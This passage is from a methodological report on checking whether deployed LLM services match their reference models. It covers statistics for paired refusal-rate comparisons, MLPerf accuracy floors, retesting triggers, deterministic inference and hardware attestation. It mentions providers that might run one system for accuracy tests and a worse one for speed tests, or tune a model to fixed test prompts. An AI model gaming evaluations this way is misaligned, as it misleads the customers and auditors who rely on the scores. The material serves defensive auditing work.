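Testing the deployed system requires a list of everything that can change an answer, including the weights, precision, inference engine, chip, chat template, sampling defaults, length limits, system prompt and filters. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes a company can make after release into three layers. Changes to the model include further training and quantization. Changes to the surrounding system include new prompts, classifiers, tools, routing rules, tokenizers and limits on compute per answer. Changes to the product include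 differences between a chatbot and the API, and switching models partway through a conversation. Their examples leave out the engine, chip and compiler, which have all changed answers in experiments or incidents, so a tester should add them.

Naming the engine may not be enough. In Verma's tests, changing only the attention backend (the routine an engine uses to relate each token to earlier ones) altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also recommends reporting every score with the length cap, the actual lengths of the replies, the share that reached the cap, and the conditions that made the engine stop. Readers can then tell whether a low score came from replies that the cap cut short.

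Traffic shares help the tester decide where to start and how to combine the results. Suppose a model helps with 2% of harmful requests on the servers that handle 90% of traffic, and with 6% on the rest. The average is 2.4%, and a company that publishes only the average hides the higher rate. The company should test each configuration with the same number of prompts and publish every rate alongside the weighted average.

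Customers can't compile such a list. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, no provider's API responses disclosed the route a request had taken. The company that runs the servers can find out, as OpenAI did when it linked feedback on Codex to the hardware that produced each answer.

### Sending tests through the production route

Loading the served weights on a spare machine leaves out the gateway, the routing rules, the filters and other customers' requests, so test requests should enter the system where customers' requests do.

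Software for testing deployed systems exists. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf benchmarks for AI hardware and software. In the older MLPerf inference tests, a single process on one machine both sent the requests and ran the model. MLCommons (2026) describes a replacement, MLPerf Endpoints, that needs only a service's web address, so it can test a commercial cloud service in the same way as a company's own servers. A demonstration version came out in March 2026, and the benchmark had reached version 1.0 by 16 November, when NVIDIA (2026) published its results.

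MLPerf Endpoints varies the number of simultaneous requests and reports results only for the load levels that were run. It doesn't interpolate between them, because speed can change abruptly from one level to the next. A safety tester should do the same, because load affects batch size, which can change answers. Refusal rates measured with 8 and 64 simultaneous requests don't establish the rate with 32.

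The benchmark mainly measures speed, although MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* mentions quality targets as part of the project's mission. Companies that submit results also tune their batch settings for each load level, so the published figures describe a well-tuned system, which may not be what customers get in ordinary use.

### An accuracy floor for fast systems

The older benchmark, MLPerf Inference, already disqualifies systems that miss its accuracy targets, however fast they are. For version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) set minimum scores for gpt-oss-120b of 82.92% on AIME 2024 (eight runs per problem), 74.95% on GPQA Diamond (five runs) and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench (three runs). For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons set the minimum at 99% of the FP16 reference's score. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports on a newer round from September, so the targets may have changed.

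The rules also address the risk, present in any audit, that a company runs one system for the accuracy test and a faster, worse one for the speed test. In the gpt-oss-120b speed test, the model summarizes medical articles at low reasoning effort, which doesn't show whether it can still solve hard problems. MLCommons therefore requires submitters to repeat GPQA Diamond while the system runs in its speed mode. The average length of the summaries must also be within 10% of the reference's. If the reference averages 1,250 tokens, as the test data do, the permitted range is 1,125 to 1,375. An endpoint that produced half as many tokens as the reference, as some did in Artificial Analysis's audit, would fail.

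The floor is imprecise. Five runs of 198 questions give 990 answers, with a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so a system whose true accuracy is one point below the floor could still pass nearly one time in four. None of the three tests counts refusals, and a 99% rule would be too lenient for them. If the reference refuses 98% of harmful requests, a system that refuses 97.02% would pass, even though it gives harmful help almost 50% more often.

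### Replaying real traffic

Test questions also differ from what people ask. OpenAI's simulated deployments partly address this by having an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. Their largest errors came from differences between the simulation's environment and the production system, so the simulations should also run through that system. They test only one reply at a time, because the user's next message in the old conversation responds to the old model's answer. They therefore cannot show where a longer conversation with the new model would lead.

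Replaying users' messages raises a privacy objection, since it processes them for a purpose users may not expect. A company can replay only the messages of users who have agreed, remove names, let automatic graders do the counting, and publish only totals. Each of these safeguards makes the test worse in some way. Users who agree may ask different questions from those who don't, and graders make mistakes that go unnoticed if people aren't allowed to read the replies. A company that can't replay messages could write artificial conversations with a similar mix of lengths, languages and tools. This protects users better but leaves out whatever the company didn't think of.

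### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the reference configuration gives harmful help on 2% of harmful requests, and a tester wants to know whether a served configuration does so on 3%. If the tester compares only the totals, the formula used earlier for Anthropic's routing fault gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

requests per configuration, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

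A paired comparison can need far fewer. Some requests are much more likely than others to draw harmful help from any copy of the model, and comparing totals treats this variation as noise. Sending the same requests to both configurations removes it. Let *b* be the share of requests on which only the reference gives harmful help, and *c* the share on which only the served configuration does. The harm rate then changes by *c* − *b*, and the number of requests needed is about

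*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²] / (*c* − *b*)².

If *b* is 0.5% and *c* is 1.5%, this gives 1,560. But if the replies of the two configurations are unrelated, *b* is 0.02 × 0.97 = 1.94% and *c* is 0.03 × 0.98 = 2.94%, which gives 3,800 again. Pairing reduces the number needed only to the extent that the same requests cause problems in both configurations.

In Kaya's data, a model and its compressed copy tended to get the same label on the same request. In the forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the labels of the original and its 4-bit copy differed on 101 of 562 requests, 68 in one direction and 33 in the other. If the two versions had kept their harm rates but their replies had been unrelated, the labels would have differed on about 188. Detecting a shift of the size seen in this test takes about 360 requests if the labels are compared request by request, and about 675 if they are not.

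Testers can't know in advance how often the labels will differ, so there is a practical reason to run the null build first. For a commercial service, a suitable null is the reference configuration run against itself with the production sampling settings. If the labels differ on 4% of requests in that comparison, a test that assumed 1% will be much too small.

Errors by an automatic judge add to the noise. If the judge mislabels 0.5% of replies at random, the labels will differ on about 1% of requests for that reason alone. A person should read the replies whose labels changed, since most of the apparent changes that Kadadekar checked were scoring errors. Kaya kept the reading manageable by checking every pair of replies that the judge had labeled differently, plus, for each model, 25 random pairs labeled harmful in both configurations and 25 labeled harmless in both. That came to 400 of 1,686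 pairs, and weighting the random ones allowed an estimate for the whole set.

### Repeated samples

At the temperatures most services use, a request can draw harmful help on one try and a refusal on the next. Suppose 4% of the requests cause all the trouble. On these, the reference gives harmful help half the time and the served configuration three quarters of the time, so the overall rates are again 2% and 3%. With *K* replies per request from each configuration, the number of requests needed is about

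*n* = 7.84 × (0.0024 + 0.0175/*K*) / 0.01².

Here 0.0024 is the variance of the true difference from one request to another, and 0.0175 is the noise from drawing a single reply from each configuration. The test needs 1,560 requests with one reply per request, or about 460 requests with five replies each, which means 2,300 replies from each configuration. Repeating requests therefore takes more computing but fewer prompts, which is worthwhile when well-made harmful prompts are scarce. However, the result would depend on only about 18 troublesome requests, so it might not hold for others.

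Repeated runs also make accuracy tests more precise. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) reports that the average 95% interval on its long-document test narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points when the number of runs rose from 10 to 25. The extra runs alone should have narrowed it to about ±3.0. The firm also corrected two answer keys and changed the automatic grader, which may explain the rest.

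### Showing that two configurations are close enough

A test may detect no difference because it was too small. In the November version of the index, 24 of 103 endpoints scored below the reference by a statistically significant margin, far more than the two or three expected by chance if every endpoint matched its reference. But the index's average interval is ±4.3 points, so some of the other 79 could be a few points worse without the test detecting it.

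An equivalence test requires evidence that the configurations perform similarly. The tester chooses a margin before seeing any results, such as 1 percentage point, and calls the configurations equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. This carries at most a 5% risk of approving a configuration that is outside the margin. The test can also be inconclusive. Kaya used a margin of 5 points for Llama-3.2-3B in the forced-start test. The automatic judge's labels gave an interval from −3.0 to +3.0, which established equivalence, but the human labels gave −9.1 to +10.7, which didn't.

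A margin of 5 points would be far too wide for a model that gives harmful help on 2% of requests, because the rate could more than triple and stay within the margin. The table gives the number of requests each configuration needs for a margin of 1 point and for detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. Both columns assume an 80% chance of success and one reply per request.

| Requests on which the labels differ | To detect a rise from 2% to 3% | To show equivalence within 1 point, if both rates are 2% |
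|---|---|---|
| 1% | 780 | 860 |
| 2% | 1,560 | 1,710 |
| 3% | 2,340 | 2,570 |
| As many as with unrelated replies | 3,820 | 3,360 |

The smallest figures need care. If labels differ on 1% of 780 requests, the result depends on about eight replies, and two mistakes by the judge could change the conclusion.

A service can also become worse by refusing harmless requests or giving poorer answers, so the comparison should include ordinary prompts as well as harmful ones. Kadadekar pairs three safety sets (harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that invite bias) with three ordinary ones (general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness). If answers to both kinds change equally often, the model's output is probably just unstable. If only the safety answers change, refusals need a closer look. In one of Kadadekar's four studies, the automatic judge saw only the prompt and the reply, so it could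 not favor any configuration.

Testing many configurations produces more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Kaya's study corrects for this with Holm's method. For 20 comparisons, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.

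### The cost of many configurations

A service with three types of chip, two precisions, four regions and three clouds could have 72 configurations. Sending 3,800 requests to each, with 1,000 tokens per reply, would generate about 274 million tokens. At the prices hosts charge for gpt-oss-120b on OpenRouter, that would cost between $41 and $260, so short safety tests of an open model are cheap even without pairing. Long tests are expensive, since a full run of Moonshot's Kimi verifier takes 240 chip-hours and 72 configurations would take more than 17,000. MLCommons repeats only GPQA Diamond in speed mode because it found repeating all three accuracy tests too expensive.

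Testers can cut the number of configurations as well as the number of prompts. With the settings above, 12 well-chosen configurations cover every possible pair of settings, such as each chip with each precision and each region with each cloud. These tests could still miss a fault that needs three particular settings together. Anthropic's compiler bug, which appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, is the kind of fault they might miss.

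Kadadekar recommends checking quantization first, then batching on the exact model and engine in use, then which requests share a batch. This order follows the size of the effects. In Kadadekar's experiments, quantization had much larger effects than batching. A company with a limited budget could run the full comparison on every precision it serves and a shorter one on the other settings.

### When to test again

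The triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose come in three kinds:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold while the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
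| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The capability and drift triggers work only if the company is already testing, because they depend on measured changes. A component trigger needs no measurement, since the company knows when it edits a prompt or a routing rule. This trigger would have covered the lower default effort and the word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code, as well as the traffic change that worsened the misrouting of Sonnet 4. It would have missed the removal of the workaround on Anthropic's TPU servers, unless its list of components also included engines and compilers.

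Under the proposal, a component change requires only disclosure. A stronger rule would also require a short paired comparison, followed by a full evaluation if the result falls outside the margin. With disclosure alone, customers would learn that a prompt had changed but not whether the change mattered. Disclosure alone is cheaper, though, and a company that edits its prompts every day might spend more on tests than on edits under the stronger rule. Forbidding some changes could reduce the testing burden. For a speed test of DeepSeek-R1 with speculative decoding, MLCommons requires every submitter to use the official draft component and prohibits retraining or quantizing it, so nobody has to test altered versions.

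Abraham and Bucknall do not specify where to set the thresholds. To detect drift, a company could compare a configuration with itself many times and set the threshold at a level that only one comparison in 100 exceeds. One check a day would then produce about four false alarms a year for each configuration, or 44 for 12 configurations. A threshold that only one comparison in 1,000 exceeds would reduce the total to about four, but a fault would have to be larger to be detected.

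### Testing after release

Triggers cannot catch a fault that someone introduced unknowingly. Anthropic's promise to run quality tests continuously on its production systems addresses this, and those tests could also cover refusals. Sending 550 harmful requests a day to each group of servers adds up to about 3,800 in a week, enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3% even without pairing. Detecting a rise to 6% takes only about 370 requests from each period, so one day's results would probably reveal it. Engineers who check the running total every day will see more false alarms than the formula allows for, so they need a stricter threshold for each check.

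A fixed set of test prompts becomes less useful over time. Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may optimize for those prompts while the model's other behavior drifts. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a private set, though neither fully solves the problem. Repeated prompts can also be unrepresentative even if no company optimizes for them. If the engine saves its calculations for recent prompts, it may process a repeated test prompt differently from a customer's new question.

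Rotating the test set normally makes it hard to compare scores from month to month. Pairing avoids this because the tester also sends each new set to a reference copy of the model on the same day and looks only at the difference between the two scores. Outsiders can do this for an open-weight model by running their own reference copy, as Artificial Analysis does. For a closed model, only the developer and the companies it authorizes have the weights needed to run one.

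### Deterministic inference as a remedy

Deterministic inference can remove some of this variation by making the engine do the arithmetic in the same way whatever else is in the batch. In Kadadekar's rerun of unstable prompts, batch-invariant routines removed every change. That experiment covered one version of vLLM, one type of chip and three models of up to 3 billion parameters.

SGLang's deterministic mode is 34% slower on average. If that means 34% fewer tokens per second, a host needs about 1.5 times as many chips to serve the same customers. Kadadekar reports no speed figures for vLLM's setting.

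A host could run deterministic inference on a small share of its servers and use them to find the cause of a problem. If they handled 2% of the traffic, the host would need only about 1% more chips. Suppose a served model gives harmful help on 30 requests that the reference refuses. If the host sends those requests through the deterministic servers and the refusals return, batching probably caused the change. If the harmful replies remain, the host should check the weights, the template or the settings. The deterministic servers can't stand in for the others in a safety test, though, because most customers don't use them. Kadadekar advises testing refusals on the same routines that customers get.

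A deterministic engine can still give different answers on two types of chip, and it will repeat a harmful answer as consistently as a harmless one. Determinism also doesn't keep the model version the same. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish a control such as temperature 0 or a fixed seed, which reduces variation within one snapshot, from a guarantee that the host will still be serving that snapshot next month.

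### Letting outsiders check the version

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they found between a name and a version. An evaluator can record the hash when running a test, so that anyone can call the same version later.

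They also write that the evaluator can then confirm that the two versions are bit-for-bit identical. The hash is a much better label than an alias, but the host applies it and the customer can't see the files on the server, so this confirmation holds only if Replicate actually runs the deployment that the hash identifies.

Hardware attestation could reduce the need to trust the host. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that contain a secret signing key. When a protected machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads, and the processor signs the result. A customer can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with one the evaluator has published. If the hash covers the weights, a host that had swapped them for a cheaper copy could not produce the right signed hash.

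The evaluator would have to test one exact build, publish its hash and persuade the host to start the same build. Even then, the attestation signature would cover only what that machine loaded. A filter on another machine would need its own attestation, as would the gateway that decides which machine gets the request. Attestation also can't detect a mistake in the tested build, so a server with Anthropic's compiler bug could have produced a valid signature. Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

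Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets, such as their system prompts or the design of their filters. Publishing hashes largely avoids this problem, because a company can publish the hash of a file without revealing the file. The company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could work out a short entry, such as the precision, by hashing the few possible values and checking for a match. An auditor bound to secrecy could later receive the file and the string and confirm that they produce the published hash. Traffic shares are harder to protect this way, since customers can use them only if they can read them. A company could instead publish ranges, such as "under 1%" or "10% to 30%".

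Outsiders also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking, with conditions that could include open methods, no commercial purpose and notice to the provider. The noncommercial condition could exclude a firm like Artificial Analysis, which runs one of the few regular audits of hosts. Notice should come after the test, because a host that knows the date beforehand can prepare.

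### Open weights and what a small host can do in a day

The proposals so far suit companies that control their own service. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that open-weight models are harder to cover because anyone can download and alter the weights, and they leave that case to future work. The developer can't test every copy, but it can publish what others need to test their own, including hashes of the weight files, the chat template, the recommended settings and a set of prompts with reference scores. Moonshot's verifier and the MLPerf floors already do part of this for a few models, but nobody can make people who run models on their own computers use them.

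A small host with one open model and one configuration could do a useful version of the protocol in a day. It can start by checking that the hashes of its weight files match those on the developer's release page. It can then format a few conversations with both its production template and the developer's code and check that the tokens match exactly, which would reveal an extra start token or a missing newline in minutes. The host should also record its sampling defaults and context limit, and turn off any repetition penalty that the developer doesn't recommend.

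To set the output cap, Verma raises it on a small set of prompts until almost no replies hit it and the score stops rising by more than a preset amount. This happened at about 512 tokens in Verma's test of Qwen3-8B on school math, but a reasoning model may need tens of thousands.

The host can then run the safety comparison. Public sets supply enough prompts for a rough test, since the two main ones that Kaya used had 962 between them. At 1,000 tokens per reply, 1,000 replies come to a million tokens for each configuration. At the speeds that *The Silent Hyperparameter* reports for Qwen3 30B with one request at a time, generating them would take 23 hours with the transformers library and about two with SGLang. A small host should therefore run its reference copy on a fast engine with the developer's recommended settings, even though that reference is itself a particular configuration. If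 the labels differ on 3% of the requests, someone has to read 30 pairs of replies, which would take perhaps an hour.

A provider hosting gpt-oss-120b could run GPQA Diamond five times overnight and compare the score with MLPerf's minimum of 74.95%. If its customers build agents, it could instead run the 500 tool-calling tasks that Artificial Analysis uses, three times each. The provider can publish the results and settings on a dated page, and repeat the template check and the safety comparison whenever it updates the engine.

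A test of this size can catch a broken template or a badly quantized copy, but not a rare harm. If none of the 1,000 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300 harmful replies per 100,000 such requests.
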